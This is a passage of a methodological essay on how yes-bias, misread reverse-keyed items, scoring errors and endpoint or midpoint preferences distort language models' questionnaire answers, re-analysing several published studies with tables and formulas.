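The models also answered the same questions with three kinds of misspelling, which don't change people's answers. If misspellings shift a model's answers as much as the suggestive wording does, the shift is weak evidence of yes-bias. The average shifts for the suggestive wording follow. They must be in percentage points, because some of the study's averages exceed 50, the number of answers per question.

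| Model | Shift toward the suggested answer | Misspellings with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | −11.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | +7.3 | None |
| Llama 2 7B chat | +1.1 (not significant) | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | +1.9 (not significant) | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | +11.1 | None |
| Solar (a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B) | +18.5 | None |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +5.5 | 3 of 3 |
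| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +6.5 | 1 of 3 |

Tjuatja and colleagues tested models for five survey biases, including the effects of option order and of wording a question with "allow" or "forbid", and conclude that the models generally don't behave like people. No model followed the human pattern on all five. The results for yes-bias alone are less negative. Six of the nine models moved significantly toward the suggested answer, and the three with 70 billion parameters did so without reacting significantly to misspellings, which is the human pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weaker case, because misspellings moved its answers by 12 to 29 points in the opposite direction.

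*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* offers a possible explanation for its result. All three of its models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly, and raters may prefer models that agree with them. Of the Llama 2 models in the table, only the chat versions went through RLHF. The shift was about the same in the two 7B models, larger in the 70B chat model than in the plain one, and negative in the plain 13B model but roughly zero in the chat version. This is weak support at best for the explanation, especially as the chat models had also received other fine-tuning.

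Braun objects to the rewritten questions because "Wouldn't you agree…?" and "Don't you think…?" are negative yes/no questions, and it isn't always clear that "yes" means agreement. Such negative wording also affects how people answer. The objection is sound, although the meaning of "yes" is clear enough in most of the published examples. A more serious problem is that "Wouldn't you agree…?" reveals what the questioner thinks. A model that says "yes" may be deferring to the user and might have no tendency to agree with a statement that nobody has endorsed.

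### Five ways of asking about a contract clause

Braun designed his own study to avoid this ambiguity. It used about 7,600 questions with known correct answers from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. All the texts were legal, but some tasks needed little legal knowledge, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o) answered every question in five phrasings, each in a separate request. With A as the first option ("valid" in this example), the phrasings were:

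| Phrasing | Example | Answer that means A |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "What kind of clause is this?" (valid or void) | Valid |
| Yes/no | "Is this clause valid?" | Yes |
| Agreement | "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" | Yes |
| Negated agreement | "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" | Ambiguous |
| Disagreement | "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" | No |

In English, all five models answered "no" to the yes/no question more often than they chose option B in the neutral phrasing, with increases of 31% to 203%. The two agreement phrasings also raised the number of "no" answers in every model. In the disagreement phrasing, where "no" meant the opposite, "no" answers still outnumbered the neutral B answers in four of the five models. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German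 or Polish.

The increases are relative to the number of neutral B answers, so they look larger than they are. For example, Gemma's 144% rise on the yes/no question is a change from 12% to 29% of its answers.

A bigger problem lies in the disagreement condition, where this re-reading of Braun's published counts reaches a different conclusion from his. When asked neutrally, Llama-3.1-8B chose A 2,915 times and B 479 times. In the disagreement condition, "no, I don't disagree" means A, so a consistent model would have answered "no" 2,915 times. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,390 times, less than half as often. Braun reports a 190% increase because he compares these 1,390 answers with the 479 neutral B answers.

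The table below gives the number of answers that mean A, out of 3,394 English questions.

| Model | Neutral | Yes/no ("yes") | Agreement ("yes") | Disagreement ("no") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,279 | 1,390 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 1,416 | 734 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 2,557 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 1,289 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,417 | 1,476 |
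| Correct total | 1,679 | 1,679 | 1,679 | 1,679 |

The last column is lower than the neutral one for all five models. It would be higher if they simply favoured the word "no". The models rejected A more often than in their neutral answers, whether rejecting it meant saying "no" or "yes". This looks like a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes, which is no-bias in the psychologists' sense.

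But that explanation also fails, because the neutral answers are a poor baseline. All five models chose A too often when asked neutrally, mostly because of one task. It presented 1,246 contract clauses, 623 of which limited a party's liability, and the neutral question asked the models to choose between "Cap" and "Uncapped". Mistral answered "Cap" every time and GPT-4o did so 1,226 times, perhaps because "Uncapped" is an odd description of a clause that has nothing to do with liability. When the question became "Does the clause specify a cap on liability…?", they answered "yes" only 233 and 214 times, respectively. For three models, this task accounts for 72 to 86% of the fall in A answers between the neutral and the yes/no phrasing. For Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, it accounts for more than the whole fall, because their A answers rose on the other tasks combined.

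Without that task, 2,148 English questions remain:

| Model | Neutral | Yes/no ("yes") | Agreement ("yes") | Disagreement ("no") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,674 | 1,547 | 1,634 | 1,061 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,458 | 1,073 | 1,138 | 558 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,807 | 1,700 | 1,823 | 1,041 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 940 | 1,054 | 1,074 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | 903 | 1,035 | 1,145 | 1,140 |
| Correct total | 1,056 | 1,056 | 1,056 | 1,056 |

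When asked the plain yes/no question, no model answers "no" noticeably too often, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma answer "yes" hundreds of times too often. When asked whether they disagree, Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B answer "yes" far too often, while the other three models come close to the correct total. The English data therefore support neither a general preference for the word "no" nor a general tendency to reject the proposition. Wording changes the answers a great deal, as Braun's significance tests also confirm, and the direction of the change depends on the model and the task.

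A correct total of "yes" answers doesn't imply that the individual answers are correct, either. When asked whether it disagreed that a sentence defined a term, Llama-3.1-8B said "yes" for 390 of the 691 definitions but only 144 of the 646 other sentences. This pattern is backwards, as if the model had been asked whether it agreed.

This re-reading depends on the labels in Braun's table of counts being correct. Braun writes that he inverted the disagreement answers before scoring them, but his appendix lists GPT-4o's accuracy on one task in this condition as 5%, compared with 95% on the plain yes/no version. Most likely, he scored "yes" as A by mistake in the appendix. If the labels in the table were wrong instead, all five models would have said "no" too often when asked whether they disagreed, and his conclusion would be much stronger. But GPT-4o would then have treated "disagree" as "agree"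 on almost every question in that task, which is hard to believe.

His data do support his complaint about negative questions. In English, each of the five models gave 130 to 264 more "yes" answers to "Don't you agree…?" than to "Do you agree…?"

### Leans in both directions

A more recent study, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), can separate a preference for a word from a tendency to accept statements. It tested 29 models on short English problems about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir will probably be at the party, it follows that he might be there, but the reverse doesn't follow. The benchmark has 14,320 prompts, which ask about each conclusion both plainly ("Is it true that…?") and in negated form ("Is it false that…?"), with several variants of each. "Yes" is correct for valid conclusions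 in the plain form and for invalid ones in the negated form.

The study measures bias as accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus accuracy on questions where "no" is correct, giving plain and negated questions equal weight. A model that always says "yes" scores +1, and one that always says "no" scores −1. A model that accepts every conclusion says "yes" to all the plain questions and "no" to all the negated ones. It scores 0 because it correctly answers half of the questions where "yes" is correct and half of those where "no" is correct. The measure therefore detects a preference for the word "yes" or "no", but not yes-bias in the psychologists' sense.

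Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no". The values ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. The direction varied even within the Qwen3 family, where the 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B models leaned toward "yes" and the 4B, 14B and 32B models toward "no". Meyer and colleagues also found leans in both directions when they gave personality items to 56 models.

Converting the published accuracies into percentages of "yes" answers shows how differently a bias can arise:

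| Question | Correct answer | Qwen3 0.6B | Granite 3.2 8B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid conclusion, plain | Yes | 99.7% | 40.6% | 89.2% |
| Invalid conclusion, plain | No | 97.0% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| Valid conclusion, negated | No | 84.0% | 13.7% | 23.8% |
| Invalid conclusion, negated | Yes | 87.8% | 16.9% | 24.8% |
| Bias | | +0.84 | −0.60 | −0.25 |

Qwen3 0.6B said "yes" to nearly everything, and Granite said "no" most of the time in all four groups, so each preferred one word. On plain questions, Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished valid from invalid conclusions well and made about equally many mistakes of each kind. Its bias came almost entirely from the negated questions, where it said "no" about three quarters of the time whether or not that was correct. Calling this a preference for "no" would be misleading, because the bias disappeared when the question contained no negation.

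Hasan and colleagues argue that negation isn't the main source of the biases they found. They score each model by its accuracy on whichever answer, "yes" or "no", it gets right less often. Scoring the models on the plain questions alone ranks them in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. This is convincing for the panel as a whole, where the small models with extreme biases stand out with or without the negated questions. But it doesn't rule out an effect of negation on particular models, as the Opus figures show.

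Some of the trouble with negated questions may also come from how the benchmark scores them. An additional test compared "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?", scoring both against the same correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 23.5% of the first kind and 84.5% of the second, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. But in ordinary English, "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" usually means that it is correct. The study acknowledges this ambiguity, and accuracy this far below chance suggests that the model followed the ordinary reading and was marked wrong for it. The main set of negated questions includes "Does it not follow that…?", which has the same problem. Braun's objection to negative yes/no questions therefore also applies to recent models.

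The biases also depend on the content. On the easiest type of problem, inferring "might" from "probably", 28 of the 29 models leaned toward "yes". On the two types with the lowest accuracy, the models split almost evenly between leaning toward "yes" and leaning toward "no". The study switched off or reduced the models' reasoning where possible and read only the first word of each answer, so models that work through a problem before answering may show smaller biases.

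A model's bias on one kind of question doesn't reliably predict its bias on another. Llama-3.1-8B had almost no bias on the logic problems (+0.03), though its accuracy there was close to chance, and it said "yes" far too often to Braun's plain legal questions, excluding the liability task. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the 70B chat version of Llama 2 had the same agree bias on the personality questionnaire, but the suggestive survey wording shifted Llama 2's answers twice as much. Similarly, Rorer's followers stress that measures of acquiescence correlate weakly in people. A researcher who wants to correct a model's agreeableness score therefore has to measure the bias on the personality items themselves, with the same answer labels and the same prompt, rather than subtract the model's "no" rate on a logic test.

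## Finding out why a model fails reverse-keyed items

A model's agree bias shows that its answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are inconsistent, but not why. The cause affects how a researcher should score the scale. If the model tends to agree regardless of content, its average over a balanced scale is the best estimate of its trait, because the tendency cancels out. If it misreads the reversed items, those answers only add errors, and the forward-keyed items alone give a better estimate.

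### Six causes and how to test for them

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | Ask about the trait in several wordings, half of them reversed | Agreement is too high in all of them |
| Misread negation | Add "not" to both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items | Errors follow the word "not", whatever the key |
| Ignored content | Replace the statement with scrambled words | The answer stays the same |
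| Unfamiliar word | Replace the word with a common synonym | The contradiction disappears |
| Real difference in meaning | Ask people whether someone could honestly agree with both items | They can describe such a person |
| Scoring mistake | Read the raw answers to an item with an obvious answer | The raw answer is right but the score is wrong |

Four wordings of one statement are enough to separate most of these causes. Here are the raw answers that six imaginary respondents would give:

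| Respondent | "I am talkative" | "I am not talkative" | "I am quiet" | "I am not quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative and frank | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| The same, but leans toward agreeing | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Ignores the content | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Overlooks "not" | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't know the word "quiet" | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Talkative with friends, quiet with strangers | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

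If the only reversed item is "I am quiet", a respondent that overlooks the word "not" still looks consistent, because the item doesn't contain it. A respondent that is quiet with strangers looks like a yes-sayer if it also agrees that it is talkative.

A scoring mistake doesn't appear in this table because it leaves the raw answers intact. To find one, a researcher can run an invented answer sheet with 5 for every item through the scoring program. On a balanced five-point scale, a correct program returns 3.

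### How a few careless people create a false factor

When people answer questionnaires, reversed items often produce a false second factor. Schmitt and Stults suggested in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items* (1985) that the cause might be careless respondents, who answer reversed items as if they were keyed in the same direction as the rest. In their simulations, a clear factor of reversed items appeared when only 10% of respondents did this. Woods found in *Careless Responding to Reverse-Worded Items* (2006) that about the same share could lead researchers to reject a one-factor model of a scale that did measure one trait.

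A short calculation shows how so few people can have this effect. Suppose that careful respondents' answers lie μ steps from the midpoint on average, that the trait has variance v, and that a share c of respondents overlooks every reversal. After reverse-scoring, the covariances (how strongly two items rise and fall together) are:

two forward-keyed items: v

two reverse-keyed items: v + 4c(1 − c)μ²

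one of each: (1 − 2c)v

If c = 0.1, μ = 1, and the trait and the noise in each answer both have a variance of 0.5, two forward-keyed items correlate at 0.50, two reverse-keyed items at 0.63, and a forward-keyed item and a reverse-keyed item at 0.34. The reverse-keyed items form a separate group because the careless respondents score low on all of them.

The same thing can happen when a study pools many models or simulated people. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, five of the 56 models (9%) gave every item the same number. These models also contradicted themselves on every pair, though not by misreading reversals in quite the way the simulations assume.

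If every respondent overlooks the reversals (c = 1), the covariance between the two kinds of item becomes −v. The result is the same if respondents answer correctly but the researcher forgets to flip their answers to the reverse-keyed items. The researcher needs the raw answers to tell whether the respondents or the scoring is at fault.

### Do models notice a negation?

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, asked 17 models whether they agreed, yes or no, with 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires. They then changed each question in four ways. Listing "no" before "yes" or asking for "true" or "false" instead should leave the answer the same. Adding a word such as "not" (direct negation) or reversing the meaning without a negation word (paraphrastic negation) should reverse the answer. A model's score for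 each change was the share of questions on which its answer stayed the same or reversed as it should.

The researchers ran these tests on the 15 models that reliably gave valid answers. All 15 did better than chance when the order of the options changed, and most scored over 0.7. Ten scored close to 0.5 or worse on negation. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 0.6 on all four tests, a threshold the researchers chose by inspecting the results.

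A negation score near 0.5 is hard to interpret without the other scores. A model that answers at random gets about 0.5 on every test, while one that always answers "yes" gets 1 on the tests that change the option order or answer words and 0 on both negation tests. Shu and colleagues therefore warn that consistency across option orders doesn't prove a model is good. BLOOMZ-1B1, for example, was consistent between yes/no and true/false but not under negation, which suggests it mostly gave the same answer regardless of the question.

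One way to combine the scores is to compare how often a model changes its answers when the item is negated with how often it does so when only the order of the options changes. If it changes 50% of its answers under negation and 10% under reordering, it is clearly reacting to the negation. If both figures are 50%, there is no evidence that it is reacting to the negation.

Every model did worse on paraphrastic negation than on direct negation. The researchers suggest that a paraphrase demands a deeper understanding of the statement, but it may also be a less exact opposite, so an honest respondent could reject both versions. The researchers removed explicit negations from the original statements before reversing them, so the test has no items like "I am not quiet", which would separate the effect of "not" from the effect of reversal.

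Across ten models, average consistency under negation fell with every personality prompt tested, even one that began "You are a normal person". But consistency improved on some scales that matched the assigned personality, such as extraversion scales for a model told to be an extrovert.

More recent models do better than these. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit published in August 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models answer a survey in the role of particular employees. Across these roles, raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should, in all 31 models that they tested repeatedly. But negation still causes errors, as Claude Opus 4.7's answers to the negated logic questions showed, so it is useful to look separately at reversed items without negations, as Meyer and colleagues did in their 56-model study.

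### Unfamiliar words and loose opposites

Single adjectives avoid most problems of sentence structure, so they are useful for finding failures of vocabulary and meaning. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, created 310 fictional people with GPT-4. The model played each person from a short biography and rated, on a nine-point scale, how accurately each of 1,710 adjectives described that person. The list included 342 pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "unkind".

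The researchers scored each pair from 0 to 1, giving 0.875 to answers one step away from exact opposites and 0.75 to answers two steps away. 83% of the pairs scored at least 0.75, which they interpret as strong consistency. The formula 1 − |a + b − 10|/8, where a and b are the two ratings, matches this scoring. If this is the formula they used, the score is too lenient. Choosing the midpoint, 5, for both words scores a perfect 1, and choosing 6 for both scores 0.75, even though it means mildly agreeing with a word and its opposite.

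The pairs with the lowest scores are more informative than the average:

| Pair | Consistency | What the simulated people did |
|---|---|---|
| derogatory / underogatory | 0.06 | Over 80% chose "Extremely Inaccurate" for both |
| ladylike / unladylike | 0.289 | Men rejected both |
| impressionable / unimpressionable | 0.309 | Many endorsed both |

"Underogatory" is so rare that the *Oxford English Dictionary* has only one piece of evidence for it, from 1659. Mercer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 couldn't work out its meaning from its parts. This is plausible, but the model may instead have rejected anything containing the word "derogatory". In a second simulated population, "adulterous" and "unadulterous" were on a list of words that each got the same rating from every person, and the researchers say that everyone rejected the notions on that list. If that includes "unadulterous", an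 unpleasant root may be enough to make the model reject a word. Asking the model to define "underogatory" and then testing "respectful" in its place would help decide between these explanations.

Of the 200 simulated people who answered "ladylike" and "unladylike" inconsistently, 199 were men. The researchers see this as evidence of rigid gender stereotypes. The two words also don't cover everyone, since a man can reasonably think neither applies to him. A reversed item that presupposes something about the respondent will cause the same problem when a model answers as itself. An AI assistant might reject both "I sleep well" and "I sleep badly" without being biased toward answering no.

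"Impressionable" and "unimpressionable" probably have the same problem as "thrifty" and "generous", since both words can be compliments. In the explanations given with the ratings, "impressionable" meant open to learning and "unimpressionable" meant steadfast. Asking a model to explain its ratings is a quick way to find such cases, but the explanation may not reflect what produced the rating, so a researcher should also test a less ambiguous pair.

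### Telling yes-bias from misread reversals

Comparing models with people who answered the same items makes it easier to separate these two causes. Both audits by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, with 68 items about work performance, engagement at work and organisational change. Thirteen items are reverse-keyed, five in a scale of attitudes toward change and eight in a scale of engagement with change. The models received eleven facts about each of 100 employees, such as age, position and sector, and answered the Lithuanian items as if they were that person. The task requires the models to understand reversed items, but the results don't measure self-presentation.

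The August audit covered 37 models that write their answers as text. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) rescored 36 of them and added 11 newer ones. It also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the answer scale instead of text.

The table below gives the difference between models and people in average raw agreement, measured in standard deviations of people's scores on an index of general agreement.

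| Model | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 |
| Jev 1.13 | +1.10 | +0.92 |
| Kev 4B | +0.18 | +2.95 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 |
| gpt-5.4-mini (text) | +0.35 | +0.07 |
| Median of 47 text models | −1.20 | +1.40 |

Solar Decide Flash and Jev agreed more than people did with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, by similar amounts, as yes-bias predicts. Kev agreed too much only with the reverse-keyed items, so it probably misread some of them. The median text model agreed less than people did with forward-keyed items and more with reverse-keyed ones. This could happen without any misreading if the model simulated employees with milder attitudes or chose the middle of the scale too often, which the text models also did.

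Microsoft-Decision-1 is the clearest failure. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.86 for people. Flipping the reversed items brought every other model's answers closer to the human ones, but increased this model's distance from them from 0.29 to 0.55. A mix-up about which end of the answer scale meant agreement would have affected the forward-keyed items too, but those answers stayed much closer to the human average.

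Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė say the model answered most negated statements as if they were worded positively. But "I usually resist new ideas" contains no negation, at least in English. The model may have responded to the topic of new ideas and ignored the word "resist". Adding the item "I never resist new ideas" would help, because a model that responds only to the topic would agree with it too, while one that takes "resist" to mean "welcome" would disagree.

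Low confidence doesn't reliably reveal a misreading. Twelve of the fourteen decision models spread their probabilities more widely on reversed items than on forward-keyed ones, which suggests that the reversed items were harder for them. But Microsoft-Decision-1 was equally confident on both.

The October audit also reports a "keying gap", the average raw answer to forward-keyed items minus the average raw answer to reverse-keyed items. The gap was 2.00 for people and smaller for every model. The text models had a median gap of 1.20, and Microsoft-Decision-1 had a gap of 0.21. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that models separate the two kinds of wording less sharply than people do.

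That describes most of the models fairly, but the gap doesn't show that they misread anything. In the equation for raw answers, the gap equals 2(θ − m), twice the distance of the trait from the midpoint. Yes-bias cancels out, but the gap still depends on the trait, so a model that reads every item correctly gets a smaller gap if it simulates a less enthusiastic employee.

The keying gap also seems to include forward-keyed items from the two scales that have no reversed items. On the scales with reversed items, gpt-5.4-mini separated the wordings slightly more than people did, as the table shows, yet its keying gap was only 1.51. The shifts in the table are therefore better evidence than the keying gap of how models handle reversal.

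### When the researcher forgets to flip

In the first version of the August audit, the researchers made a scoring mistake, which they document in an appendix to the October paper. Their file of human answers stored the 13 reverse-keyed items already flipped, but the models' answers were still raw. On "I usually resist new ideas", people's flipped answers averaged 4.14 and gpt-5.4-mini's raw answers averaged 1.97, so the model seemed to hold the opposite attitude. People's raw answers averaged 1.86, almost the same as the model's.

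The audit ranks models by a score from 0 to 1 for how closely their answers resemble the human data in five respects, including the distribution of answers and the correlations between items. Flipping the models' answers to the 13 of 68 items affected by the error raised this score for all 36 models, by a median of 0.093. The part of the score that compares correlations rose by a median of 0.37. gpt-5.4-mini fell from first place to tenth, and MiniMax M3 moved into first.

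The measurement of yes-bias changed even more. The first version put gpt-5.4-mini 1.29 standard deviations above people, and the corrected figure is 0.21. The unflipped answers were partly at fault, but so was the original index, which subtracted the average of the reverse-keyed items from that of the forward-keyed items. This difference measures yes-bias if the scorer has already flipped the reversed items, as in the agree bias. With raw answers it gives the keying gap, which is zero for a respondent that agrees with everything and large for one that answers according to the content. The audit had applied the index to flipped human answers and raw model answers, so gpt-5.4-mini appeared to have a yes-bias largely because it had answered the reversed items according to their meaning.

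The revised August audit averages the raw forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers instead of subtracting them, so that the content cancels out. On this index, the 37 models agreed more than people by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. Scores ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite, and 29 models leaned toward agreement. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė now recommend checking the direction of reversed items on both sides of every comparison, and note that one item with a known answer is enough to catch the mistake.

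### Discarding the evidence

Researchers sometimes remove contradictory answer sheets before calculating scores. One 2024 study discarded sheets showing agreement with every item as "unreasonable". This is sensible when the aim is to measure careful people and a careless minority would distort the results. But 100 answer sheets from one model all come from the same respondent, so discarding the contradictory ones hides part of how it behaves.

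Suppose that a model fills in a balanced agreeableness scale 100 times. On 30 sheets it answers 5 to everything, and on the other 70 it answers by content and averages 4.5 after reverse-scoring:

| | Agreeableness | Agree bias |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 sheets | 4.05 | 1.2 |
| After discarding the 30 all-agree sheets | 4.5 | 0 |

Discarding the sheets removes every trace of the yes-bias and also makes the model look more agreeable, because each all-agree sheet scored only 3.

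The filter would also miss milder yes-bias. A set of answers that are all fours and fives except for a single 2 would pass, although the model may have leaned toward agreeing throughout. The filter would therefore remove the most obvious evidence of yes-bias while keeping answers that the bias may have distorted.

Researchers can reasonably drop an answer sheet when a connection fails or a reply breaks off halfway. An all-agree sheet, however, is a valid set of answers, and how often a model produces one is itself a finding. Researchers who exclude all-agree sheets should report how many there were and give the scores with and without them.

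## Measuring endpoint and midpoint preference

A respondent that answers 5 to every forward-keyed item and 1 to every reverse-keyed item has an agree bias of zero, as does one that answers 3 to every item. Detecting a preference for the ends or the middle of the scale therefore requires other measures.

### Three indices

The endpoint share is the proportion of answers at either end of the scale, and the midpoint share is the proportion in the middle category. The mean distance from the midpoint is the average number of steps between an answer and the middle, whatever the direction. Here is what four imaginary respondents get on a five-point scale:

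| Respondent | Endpoint share | Midpoint share | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only 1 and 5 | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| Answers only 2 and 4 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Answers 5 to half the items and 3 to the rest | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Answers only 3 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

A respondent that always answers moderately can have the same mean distance as one that switches between the endpoints and the midpoint, so all three indices are worth reporting.

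The indices also depend on the number of options. A respondent that picks at random chooses an endpoint 40% of the time with five options, 29% with seven and 18% on a scale from 0 to 10. A researcher can therefore compare a model with people only if both answered the same items on the same scale. A scale with an even number of options has no middle category, so it has no midpoint share.

Replies that fit none of the options need a separate count. If the researcher scores them as 3, the midpoint, as *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* did, a model that refuses a fifth of the items gets a midpoint share of at least 20% even if it never chooses 3.

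### Habit or strong opinion

The endpoint share can't show whether a model chose endpoints out of habit or because they were the right answers. A model that answers 5 to "I tell the truth" and 1 to "I insult people" could be doing either.

Using many unrelated items helps because few respondents have strong views on everything. Suppose that nobody has a habit, and that everyone gives an endpoint answer to 27% of items on average because of the content. Some respondents will still have higher endpoint shares than others. If r is the correlation between giving an endpoint answer to one item and giving one to another, the standard deviation of the endpoint share across n items is

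√(0.27 × 0.73 × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

| Number of items | Unrelated items (r = 0) | Related items (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 points | 23 points |
| 40 | 7 points | 21 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 20 points |

A respondent who chooses endpoints or midpoints 20 percentage points more often than average across 100 unrelated items is very unusual and probably has a habit of choosing them. Differences of that size are ordinary when the items are related, and adding more related items barely helps to identify a habit.

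For language models, the items must also be unrelated in how desirable they are. Honesty, tidiness and courage differ in topic, but a model biased toward favorable self-descriptions will give extreme ratings on all three. Statements such as "Autumn is more pleasant than spring" are safer because neither answer is flattering. They work better for detecting extreme responding than midpoint responding, though, since the midpoint may be the accurate answer for a model that has no preference between the seasons.

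### Why balanced keying doesn't remove the habit

In the equation that Meyer and colleagues use, a pull toward one end of the scale adds the same amount to every answer. Extreme responding instead multiplies an answer's distance from the midpoint. If s is the multiplier, the equation becomes

raw answer = m + s × k(θ − m) + b + noise

A value of s above 1 pushes answers away from the midpoint, and a value below 1 pulls them toward it. Forward-keyed items average m + s(θ − m) + b. Reverse-keyed items average m + s(θ − m) − b after the scorer flips them. The average of the two is m + s(θ − m), so b cancels out and s remains.

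The table shows average answers over several items:

| Respondent | Forward-keyed | Reverse-keyed | Trait score | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild lean | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Mild lean, distances doubled | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Strong lean | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Strong lean, distances halved | 3.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 0 |

If the trait is agreeableness, a model that leans mildly toward desirable answers can therefore outscore one that leans strongly, as the second and fourth rows show. The bias score is zero in every row, so it does not detect this problem.

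A preference for endpoints or the midpoint that only multiplies an answer's distance from the midpoint can't move the answer to the other side. A score of 3.5 on a balanced scale is therefore decent evidence that the model leans toward agreeableness, but weak evidence of how strongly it does.

The habit can also make traits correlate across models. Suppose four models lean half a step toward agreeableness and conscientiousness and half a step away from neuroticism, but have multipliers of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Their agreeableness and conscientiousness scores are both 3.25, 3.5, 3.75 and 4, and their neuroticism scores are 2.75, 2.5, 2.25 and 2. The three traits correlate perfectly, which looks as if some models describe themselves more favorably than others, although all four have the same lean. Comparing the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed halves of each scale doesn't reveal this, because the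 multiplier changes both halves equally.

Items that aren't flattering either way can help separate extreme responding from flattery, because only extreme responding pushes their answers outward. Peabody's crossed items, which give separate scores for desirability and carefulness, offer another check. If extreme responding doubles a desirability score of 0.5 and a carefulness score of 0.25, they become 1 and 0.5, so the ratio of desirability to carefulness stays the same as long as no answer reaches the end of the scale. A model with a high ratio gives more weight to desirability than to the trait, however emphatically it answers.

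### Splitting an answer into decisions

Tree-based item response models (IRTree models) treat an answer as the result of up to three yes/no decisions. The respondent first decides whether to take the middle option. If not, it picks a side of the scale, and then decides whether to choose the endpoint on that side.

| Answer | Middle? | Agreeing side? | Endpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes |
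| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | – | – |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes |

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of an answer. For example, the probability of answering 5 is the probability of avoiding the middle, times that of choosing the agreeing side, times that of going to the end. Here are two imaginary respondents that are equally likely to choose the agreeing side:

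| | Cautious | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the middle | 20% | 5% |
| Otherwise picks the agreeing side | 70% | 70% |
| Then goes to the end | 25% | 80% |
| Resulting probability of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 18, 20, 42, 14% | 23, 6, 5, 13, 53% |
| Average answer | 3.40 | 3.68 |

An ordinary average would give the emphatic respondent a higher trait score. The tree model attributes the difference to the decisions about whether to choose the midpoint and whether to choose an endpoint.

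The model estimates each probability from the respondent's tendency t and the item's own pull c:

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^−(t + c))

Each respondent has a separate tendency for each decision. The tendency for the choice of side is the trait, and its sign flips on reverse-keyed items. The tendencies toward the middle and the end keep their signs, so the method can separate them from the trait when the items are balanced. To include yes-bias, a researcher adds another tendency to the choice of side, with the same sign on both kinds of item.

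The simple version of the tree has the same weakness as the endpoint share. Someone who is extremely kind has good reason to choose 5 over 4 on a kindness item, but the simple tree counts that choice as style. In a more realistic version, the trait also influences the last decision. This version requires items on several traits to distinguish a respondent that is emphatic about kindness from one that is emphatic about everything.

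Fitting such a model requires the raw answers of many respondents to many items, including reverse-keyed ones. One answer sheet from one language model is not enough. If the language model answers 5, that may be because the item leads everyone to answer near the end of the scale or because this model tends to choose endpoints, and only other respondents' answers to the same item can help distinguish the two. Collecting one sheet from each of many language models solves that problem but still provides little information about any single one. A language model that chooses an endpoint on 3% of 68 items has given about two endpoint answers, which is very little evidence for estimating a tendency.

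Giving a model the same questionnaire twenty times provides less information than giving it to twenty respondents, because the model's answers are nearly identical each time. In the October audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė analysed the answers of 31 text models that had each played 30 employees up to 20 times. The median entropy of repeated answers to an item was 0.32 nats, compared with 1.36 nats for the answers of different people. These values correspond to random choices among about 1.4 and 3.9 equally likely options.

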